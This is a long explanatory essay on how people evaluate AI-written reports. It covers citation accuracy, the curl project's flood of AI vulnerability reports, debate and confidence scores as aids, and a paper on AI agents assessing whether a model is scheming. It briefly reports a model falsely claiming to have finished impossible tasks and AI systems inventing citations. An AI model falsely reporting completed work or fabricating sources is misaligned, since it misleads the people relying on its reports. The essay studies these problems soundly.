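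Readers were best at resisting wrong answers when they had only the sources, but that wouldn't always make them most accurate overall. At the rates in the table, adding an explanation to the sources increases accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Current systems are well above that on most questions. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible may therefore do better with both sources and explanation, even though the explanation makes her more likely to accept the AI's errors.

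People also followed Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, 70 per cent of the time compared with 83 per cent when it didn't. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

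A contradiction is useful to a non-expert because she can notice it without knowing the subject. The councillor doesn't need to understand ion exchange to see that a report gives the resin's life as five years on one page and eight on another. But Theta's explanations were no longer than 180 words, and in a report of several thousand words the councillor might forget the first figure before she reaches the second.

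### How often people open the sources

Kim's participants clicked on at least one source link in 26 per cent of the cases where they could. Of the 308, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. The rate was 64 per cent in a smaller study by the same researchers, in which 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT. People probably check more when someone is watching.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. Some of the difference in accuracy may be due to the kind of person who opens sources. Although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, nearly two thirds of the people who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

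People seem to open sources even less often in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for about 18 per cent of their searches, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. This doesn't prove that the summaries reduced clicking, but the difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and type of search.

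Many of those searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking, so 1 per cent is likely to underestimate how often someone with an important decision to make would check. Surveys give higher figures. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British Ipsos survey said they clicked through to links. But people may say they check more often than they do.

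Researchers who read AI-written reports have more reason to check them, and some learn to check more often. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied the logs of Asta, a tool that answers scientific questions with a report of several sections. Clicking on a citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper. Users opened these cards 27 per cent more often on their fourth question than on their first. About half also returned to old reports, which gave them further chances to check.

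Even people who know how research works may be willing to skip the check. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 students, researchers and software professionals to try an AI system for writing literature reviews that requires users to approve each stage before it continues. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a low rating. Islam and colleagues take the high ratings as a willingness to accept unchecked work. This is a stated intention after a short trial, and the same people might check more carefully before publishing a review under their own names. But it suggests that people can, when approval is compulsory, approve work without reading it.

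### Whether the sources support the claims

A reader who opens a source may find that the link doesn't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten AI systems, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 5 and 18 per cent of the links failed. Between 3 and 13 per cent were also missing from the Internet Archive's record of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. A Google research agent had the highest rate of these probably invented links. It cited about 113 addresses per report, so each report contained around 15 of them. The rate for OpenAI's research agent was 3.5 per cent.

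Developers can largely fix broken links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share that failed dropped below 1 per cent. But a working link may not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined reports by 14 models, including several from early 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases.

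A claim that its source doesn't support may still be true, since the page may not mention it. The method could also exaggerate the problem, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, and some of those may have needed no source. An AI made the judgements, although the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of them. Still, the method is unlikely to explain all of such a high failure rate.

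More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two uses of its search tools, 79 per cent of its cited claims passed the check, but only 17 per cent passed when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would see no difference and might even trust the longer search more.

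A non-expert who takes the absence of a contradiction as support is especially likely to miss errors when she checks sources. She knows something is wrong if a link is dead, but if it opens a page about resin filters she is reassured, even when the page doesn't say how long the resin lasts. To catch the error, she has to find the relevant part of the page and compare it with the claim.

Opening a few sources can quickly show whether a report cites carefully. If the sources support 60 per cent of its cited claims and the councillor checks five at random, she has a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one unsupported claim. But many reports would fail this test, so it may not help her choose between them. She would probably do better to check the claims that could change her vote, such as the running cost of each plant, than those about the history of water treatment.

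### Quoting the source

AI systems make fewer mistakes when they copy a passage than when they combine several sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in which some agents take notes and another writes the report from them. Errors included missing or incomplete citations as well as invented claims. In the highest-ranked system, about 4 per cent of the extracts from single documents had lost important context. Errors appeared in 62 per cent of the sampled sentences in summaries of several documents and 71 per cent of those in the research notes.

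Another of the systems summarised single documents instead of copying word for word, and fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences in those summaries had errors. Most errors seem to begin when an agent merges material from several sources and loses track of which source each piece came from. Hirsch and colleagues used an AI to classify the errors, and it agreed with human judges on 76 per cent of 50 sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between the stages are large. When the researchers gave the agent writing the report original extracts instead of notes, and told it not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points.

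Quotations can help the reader for a similar reason. If the report puts the sentence about resin life next to its own claim, the councillor can compare the two in seconds. Another paragraph on why the claim is plausible gives her more to read but nothing to compare it with. The most promising aids in these experiments, such as Irons's passages and Kim's sources, led people to the evidence itself. General warnings seem to help less. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not clearly change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, probably because people then knew where to look.

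It also matters who chooses the passage. In Irons's experiment, a simple program picked the paragraphs by matching words. If the AI that wrote the report picks them instead, it may quote the study that supports its recommendation and leave out the one that doesn't. A separate search for evidence on the other filter would reduce that risk.

Even a well-chosen quotation only lets the councillor check that the report matches its source. She can confirm that the pilot study measured a resin life of five years, but she may not know that organic matter in the water shortens the resin's life. A water engineer would know to ask what kind of water the study used.

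## What happens when reports outnumber the people who can check them

The councillor has one decision to make, and the town could pay an engineer to check her ten reports. Some organisations receive AI reports every day, often from strangers, and expertise alone doesn't solve their problem. Someone who has worked on a program for thirty years can usually tell whether a report about it is right, but checking takes time, and AI has made reports far quicker to write than to check.

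### The curl project

Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. People who think they have found a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit) report it to the project, and a small security team decides whether it is real.

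During 2025 and early 2026, the curl team received a flood of reports about flaws that an AI had invented. The project was then paying bounties for real flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports Stenberg's theory that people sent them for the money. If a report costs ten cents to generate, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 makes it worth sending, since someone else has to spend the time reading it.

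Stenberg first required senders to disclose any use of AI, but they were honest about it only in the first few reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying bounties.

By April the invented reports had almost disappeared. The team was confirming 15 or 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and a growing share of the others described ordinary bugs. Ending the bounty may have helped. But when Stenberg asked around, people from more than two dozen other projects said they had seen the same change, so better AI models probably explain most of it.

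The better reports made more work for the team. By May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), an email newsletter, mentions a Thursday that month when 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as the project used to get in two months. The team can dismiss a false report once someone has refuted it, but after a true one somebody has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning. Suppose rejecting a report takes one hour and dealing with a real vulnerability takes ten. A year's 450 reports would then take 450 hours if all were false, and about 1,060 hours if 15 per cent were true.

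In July curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and says they felt relief within days and went back to improving the software. But they couldn't do this permanently, because ignoring AI reports would have meant missing a serious flaw. In September an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner reported a bug that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third that curl had rated high severity since 2021, and the team brought its next release forward to fix it.

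Since 26 October the project has asked people to submit less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, and calls the change a survival strategy.

Ten days later Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were bugs without security consequences, three were not bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Therefore 11 per cent of the reports were valid if only vulnerabilities count, and 91 per cent if any real problem does. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

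He also complains that AI reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and asks senders to begin with a few sentences of their own saying what is wrong and what harm it could do. He argues that a sender who can't write them hasn't understood the flaw well enough to report it. The request makes reports quicker to read and requires some work from senders, which the bounty never did. AI has made it easier to confirm that a problem exists, because most reports now come with a script that triggers it. Someone still has to judge whether the problem matters, and many of the flaws involve combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use.

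### True reports that nobody has time to act on

Anthropic has used its Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in hundreds of free software projects, partly through Project Glasswing. The company publishes running totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. The table gives the dashboard's totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| What had happened | Number of findings |
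|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers fixed it, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck went through the 7,349 entries in the ledger and counted fewer fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). After VulnCheck removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, 217 of the remaining entries were marked as fixed, 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, and 193 had not yet gone to anyone. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about, compared with 12 per cent on Anthropic's dashboard.

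The two counts had already disagreed in September, when the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger listed 202. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026) wondered whether anyone had reviewed the ledger properly. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own figure was probably too low, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many of the reports were only weeks old in November, so some fixes were surely still to come. But by either count, at least 87 per cent of the reported flaws had no known fix.

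Most of these flaws seem to be real. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, though Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. The figure excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, which may contain more mistakes. But the programme's main difficulty is a shortage of people. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average.

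A backlog of true reports calls for a different response from a backlog of false ones. Curl could remove the reward for sending false reports, and would have lost little by deleting most of them unread. Deleting true reports leaves real flaws in place, and attackers can find those flaws with the same AI tools. Suppose the councillor's town has a repair crew that can fix five leaking pipes a week, and an AI that correctly reports eight new leaks a week. After a year, 156 known leaks are waiting. A more accurate AI would not shorten the queue, and another true report is useful only if it describes a worse leak than one the crew would otherwise have fixed.

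Maintainers then need to know which flaws are most serious, and here the AI has been less reliable. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A rating that marks nine flaws in ten as urgent is little help in deciding which to fix first. In November, however, the scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low severity.

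### A client who did not see the errors

Curl's maintainers know their code, and they can run a script to see whether a flaw is real. A government department that commissions a report usually has neither advantage. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte charged Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The department accepted the report and published it.

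Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found about 20 errors in it, including references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. He first became suspicious when he saw a book credited to a law professor at his own university, on a subject outside her field. He recognised the mistake at once because he knew her work, but an official in the department would have seen only a plausible title in a long list.

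Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, but it did not say that AI had caused the errors. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. This offers limited reassurance, because Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on a particular source.

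This was one report, so the department had enough time to read it. The errors emerged because the report was public and one reader happened to know the people it cited. If the department had received a hundred such reports, it would have needed a reader like that for each one, with no way to tell which reports needed one most.

### How undetected errors could add up

Rudge could prove that a book didn't exist, but some errors are much harder to establish. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute ask what would happen if a large body of AI research contained such errors. They consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not "scheming"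 (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. One such task is deciding what an experiment shows. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they run substitute tests, such as checking whether it answers honestly, and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Agents trained on people's approval will learn to make the same mistakes that people make in these judgements.

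Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in AI research to be harder to find. Training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the AI being tested. And because agents produce so much research, reviewers may have to hurry. Current models' errors are often easy to spot. In one test, for example, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of attempts. The paper is about work that nobody can check so directly.

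The assessment could be wrong even if every paper were sound given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the new system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the probability is about 5 per cent, which is about 50 times higher.

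In most fields, later work would expose the mistake. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but they eventually gave up the idea because of experimental results. With a safety assessment, people might not discover a mistake until a dangerous system is already in use.

One reader replied online that the paper exaggerates the danger of false confidence, because people who delegate work to someone they don't fully trust allow for that when they use the results. Researchers will notice that some AI papers are bad without knowing which, so they will give all of them less weight. Millions of AI papers may then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. The reader expects the main loss to be wasted work, but also expects some false confidence, because people may accept bad evidence that fits what they already think.

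Curl's maintainers behave much as this reply predicts. After a year of receiving reports of invented flaws, they check every claim. When an earlier Claude model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, they accepted one. The Australian department did not discount Deloitte's report, probably because it had no reason to think it should. Readers can discount AI work properly only if they know it is AI work and have seen enough bad examples. In the experiments on repeated evidence and on advice without feedback, people with neither kind of knowledge often failed to discount properly.

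Discounting papers one at a time is also not enough when they share an assumption. If the reader of the ten safety papers lets each one cut the odds by a third instead of a half, she still ends up at 1.7 per cent, when the right figure is about 5. With 20 papers she would be at 0.03 per cent. She has to limit how much all the papers together can change her estimate, however many there are, and to do that she needs to suspect that they share an assumption. Even an estimate of "thousands" of human papers' worth of evidence would be far too high if all of it depended on one theory.

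Even when the discount is large enough, it keeps people close to their earlier views, which may be wrong. Someone who already thought the new system was dangerous will keep it switched off, while an executive who thought it was safe will release it. The reply makes the related point that a decision-maker can look badly calibrated to people who started with a different opinion. But these two people can't both be right about the system, and the research that might have settled the question has not.

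Readers may also become more trusting of AI papers as the papers improve. The obvious nonsense in reports to curl vanished within months, and Stenberg now calls the reports typically accurate, which he can judge because his team tests them. Safety researchers who stopped finding obvious errors in AI papers might relax too, even though the remaining errors would be mostly the kind they can't see. This is a guess, and no experiment has yet followed researchers through such a change.

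### Whether an AI can sort the pile

An organisation that can't read every report could have an AI rank them and let its experts start at the top. For software flaws this is partly possible already, since an AI can run a report's script and discard the report if nothing happens. Ranking is harder when there is nothing to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it on proposals for AI safety research. Each of its 92 questions asked a model which of two proposals experienced safety researchers had preferred. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the questions included only comparisons about which the researchers felt strongly.

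The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human would reach 77 per cent. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than random guessing.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. A commenter on *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objects that the model did very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench*, a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' scores for the soundness of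 the work, because earlier benchmarks rarely tested whether models could judge an idea before anyone spent money on it.

Even a weak ranking can help an organisation find valuable reports. Suppose it has 100 reports, 15 of them valuable, and time to read 20. If it picks at random, it will find three of the 15 on average. Now suppose an AI ranks a valuable report above a worthless one 60 per cent of the time, and its scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width. The top 20 would then include between four and five valuable reports. At 77 per cent, they would include seven or eight. Readers would still have to remember that the reports the AI ranked low include most of the valuable ones at 60 per cent, and about half at 77 per cent.

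Bowkis and colleagues see the same weakness in letting an agent choose the few papers on which a safety assessment should rest. People could study those papers properly, but they would be trusting the agent's opinion of what is important. They suggest instead that an agent condense the whole body of research into a small number of new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of all the original papers, and the condensed version would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. This improves on simple selection because nobody needs to judge importance by eye. But the score measures agreement with the original papers, so if they all share a mistake, a condensed version with a perfect score will contain it too.

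## Whether opposing reports and stated confidence improve judgement

If the town can't afford to check the reports, it could still change how the councillor reads them. It could have one AI argue for carbon and another for the resin, with each answering the other. It could print a confidence level beside each recommendation, or ask her to write down her own choice before she opens a report. Researchers have tested all three methods on people who didn't know the subject, but with texts much shorter than a report.

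### Two AIs arguing

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. A single report in favour of the resin can leave the councillor unaware of a town where the resin failed. In a debate, the AI arguing for carbon has an incentive to mention that town. Its opponent can expect this, so hiding the failure is a poor tactic. The argument depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie, and on the judge being able to follow the exposure.

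*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, had the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a lone adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. In some sessions, GPT-4 argued instead of a person. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment used the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument and limited each debate to 900 words in total.

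More recent trials use claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims about matters such as how well cloth masks work. Two copies of GPT-4o, given scientific sources to cite, debated the claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar topics, such as 3D-printed organs, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate of up to 600 words and chose again.

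| Trial | Who argued | Right after a lone adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Debate may not have helped with GPT-4 because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when a person argued alone for a wrong answer. The nine-point gap in the most recent trial could be chance, because only 80 people heard the lone adviser and 92 read the debate. But two more groups read debates before discussing them, and among all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, the share choosing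 the right statement rose from 48 to 59 per cent.

Judges probably did so well on the stories because they could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Something similar happened in a debate printed by Carro and colleagues about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. One AI pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, but the other argued that nobody could have banned supersonic flights because the aircraft didn't exist. A reader who has never heard of Concorde has only one AI's word against the other's. The councillor would be in the same position if two AIs disagreed about how long the resin lasts.

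Debate improved calibration as well as accuracy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points after debates between people and 17 after a lone human adviser, though judges who were more than 90 per cent sure were still overconfident. Judges in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment tended to be underconfident after a debate. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, the lone adviser made people 16 points more confident but no more accurate, so their overconfidence grew from 6 to 25 points. Overconfidence fell from 17 to 10 points among those who read a debate.

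The results of the Covid trial were less favourable. Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores equivalent to 23 after a debate and 34 after a lone adviser, on a scale where lower is better and always saying 50 per cent scores 25. People who heard the debate therefore did only slightly better than if they had said 50 per cent every time, and people who heard the lone adviser did worse.

No trial used long reports, but one result suggests that debate could work in writing. The judges in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters, so reading a finished debate might help the councillor as much as taking part in a live one. Her ten reports are not yet a debate, though, because none was written in response to another. The town would have to give the best carbon report to an AI arguing for the resin and ask for a rebuttal, then give the best resin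 report to an AI arguing for carbon. A debate between two filters would also leave out the tenth report's advice, which was to test the water first.

Counting the other councillors' votes could also help. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 63 per cent after it, or 65 per cent if more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion didn't improve accuracy in the groups that held one, where 63 per cent of people were right before it and 62 per cent after. The councillors might therefore do as well by reading the debate separately and voting as by discussing it.

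### A comparison that favours debate

The lone adviser in these trials argued for the wrong answer half the time, but current AI systems are right far more than half the time on most questions. Debate may look good only because it was compared with such an unreliable adviser.

The Covid trial allows a rough test of this objection. Its results imply that people were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing a lone adviser who was right, and 37 per cent of the time after hearing one who was wrong. If they had reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right 70 per cent of the time, they would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, the same as after a debate. With an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have been right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if they had always copied the adviser's answer.

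In the most recent trial, Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Before reading any debate, five commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose the true statement between 85 and 93 per cent of the time. People who read a debate chose it 58 per cent of the time. They would have done far better to ask one of those models and believe its answer. However, the statements concerned established facts that were probably in the models' training data, unlike the best filter for a particular town.

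Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes a fairer rival to debate, an adviser that chooses its own side and is trained to be as convincing as possible. Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for, but judges are so erratic that the right side wins only 55 per cent of debates. A judge who decides debate by debate is then right 55 per cent of the time. An AI trained on thousands of such verdicts can learn that arguing for the truth wins slightly more often. It will then always argue for the truth, so its choice of side is a better guide than the judge's opinion of its arguments.

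A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments replied that the adviser that was wrong half the time was not meant as a recommendation. A judge can score 90 per cent by copying an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, so the score doesn't show whether the adviser's arguments helped. If the adviser is equally likely to be right or wrong, researchers can measure what the judge learns from the exchange. The fair comparison for an adviser that picks its own side is a debate in which an AI also picks its side, then has to defend it against the next most likely answer. Michael and colleagues also intended the lone adviser as a worst case, to represent an AI rewarded in training for sounding right on questions that people can't judge.

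Akbir Khan, first author of the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, doubts that the truth has any advantage when an adviser speaks alone. A non-expert could find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational as convincing as a proof that it is irrational, and would see the difference only by comparing them. If so, training a lone adviser to convince people does not favour true answers over false ones. Roger agrees that debate will probably work better for very capable AIs, but thinks only experiments can show when the difference starts to matter.

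Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a chatbot about law, surgery and Lojban. Half of them also read a short AI argument for each of the two possible answers. This group was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who had only the chatbot and 75 per cent for the model by itself. The four-point gain could be due to chance, and people would still have done slightly better by copying the model's answers. But the experiment didn't include rebuttals, which are supposed to be the main advantage of debate.

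Debate therefore seems most useful on questions where a single report is not much better than chance. The councillor's question may well be one of these. Allowing for shared errors, her six-to-three majority for carbon had roughly a 65 per cent chance of being right, just below the accuracy at which the Covid trial's readers would have done better with a lone adviser than with a debate. On a question that AI systems nearly always get right, she would do better to accept the answer than to set up a debate.

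### Confidence scores

A report could also include an estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such estimates are accurate and when they are not. The researchers gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the AI had low confidence in a right answer or high confidence in a wrong one, and on the other five the label was medium.

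The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average when the label was correct. When the label was reversed, the gain was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

People seem to have largely trusted the confidence labels. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people who started with a wrong answer kept it despite right advice, using an index where 1 means they kept it as often as they corrected it. The index was 0.54 when the AI expressed high confidence in its right answer and about 6 when it expressed low confidence. Confident wrong advice also did some harm, but most people who had solved a puzzle themselves kept their answer. Much of the harm from misleading labels therefore seems to have come from leading people to ignore good advice.

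On a four-point scale, participants rated the AI's usefulness at 2.48 when it sounded confident and 1.87 when it didn't. Whether the confidence label fitted made much less difference, with ratings of 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. The researchers suggest, based on this smaller difference, that participants could sense when a label was wrong.

The 20-point gain is probably larger than a real confidence score would produce. In this experiment, a fitting label always matched whether the answer was correct, whereas one in ten answers with a well-calibrated score of 90 per cent is wrong. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the fitting labels may have happened to fall on puzzles where advice was more helpful.

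Imperfect confidence ratings can still be valuable if they help the reader choose which reports to check. Suppose an AI writes reports on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 70. It marks 60 reports as high confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 as low confidence, of which 16 are right. A town that follows the 60 and pays an engineer to settle the other 40 will make six mistakes, if the engineer makes none. If the labels are meaningless, about 18 of the 60 confident reports will be wrong, so the town will make about three times as many mistakes while paying for the same number of checks.

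The councillor can't tell from one set of reports whether the confidence labels are reliable, and her town chooses water plants too rarely for her to find out. Even reliable labels may not be enough, since people in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues overruled confident predictions too often.

In the logic puzzles, accuracy improved only when the scores were right. Fregosi and colleagues asked people how confident they were but don't report how well that confidence matched their accuracy. The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues gives better evidence on calibration. It found that wording that matched the model's confidence improved readers' calibration but not their answers. Neither experiment used anything as long as a report.

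### Answering first

People who see an AI's answer straight away tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If the councillor writes down her own choice first, she has something to compare the reports with. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises research on this and related methods, called cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting an answer. Other versions make people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, show it only on request, or give the AI's explanation without its conclusion.

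The original finding was that such methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion, but people took longer and trusted the AI less. Later results are mixed. People who answer first have tended to follow wrong advice less often, but one comparison by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In studies of radiologists reading X-rays, those who answered first made less use of the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

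Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer can lead people to accept fewer of its wrong answers but reject more of its right ones. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, people who see the AI's answer at once reject 5 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, and that answering first raises these figures to 15 and 35 per cent. If the AI is right half the time, people's accuracy rises from 57.5 to 60 per cent. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, their accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent. With these figures, answering first helps only if the AI is right less than 60 per cent of the time.

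The method is also likely to help less when someone has no knowledge to draw on. If the councillor is guessing when she writes down "carbon", the note gives her little reason to doubt a wrong report. In many of the experiments on AI advice, including those by Jones and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues, people gave their own view first and wrong advice still misled them. These experiments had no group that skipped the first answer, so answering first may still have helped a little.

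Le and colleagues tested a different way to stop people from leaning on a verdict, which is to leave it out. Participants estimated whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without a prediction. The AI calculated the weight of each piece of evidence as

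weight = log [P(evidence if the price is high) / P(evidence if it is not)],

and did the same for the other two prices. If 40 per cent of expensive houses and 10 per cent of other houses are in a certain district, then being in that district multiplies the odds of a high price by four. A positive weight counts for the price and a negative one against it.

People who saw the evidence on all three prices made better judgements than those who saw a recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also failed to follow it slightly more often when it was right. The experimenters scored the probabilities people gave to each price, which measures accuracy and calibration together, so we can't tell how much each improved.

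The councillor could similarly ask for a single table of the points for and against each filter in her ten reports, without the recommendations. This would stop her from counting verdicts and would present the missing water test as a fact instead of a minority opinion. But the participants in the house-price experiments saw six facts about each house, which the AI could weigh using records of nearly 2,000 sales. Nobody has records of 2,000 water plants, so an AI would have to judge for itself how much each point matters, and she would have to decide whether to believe it.
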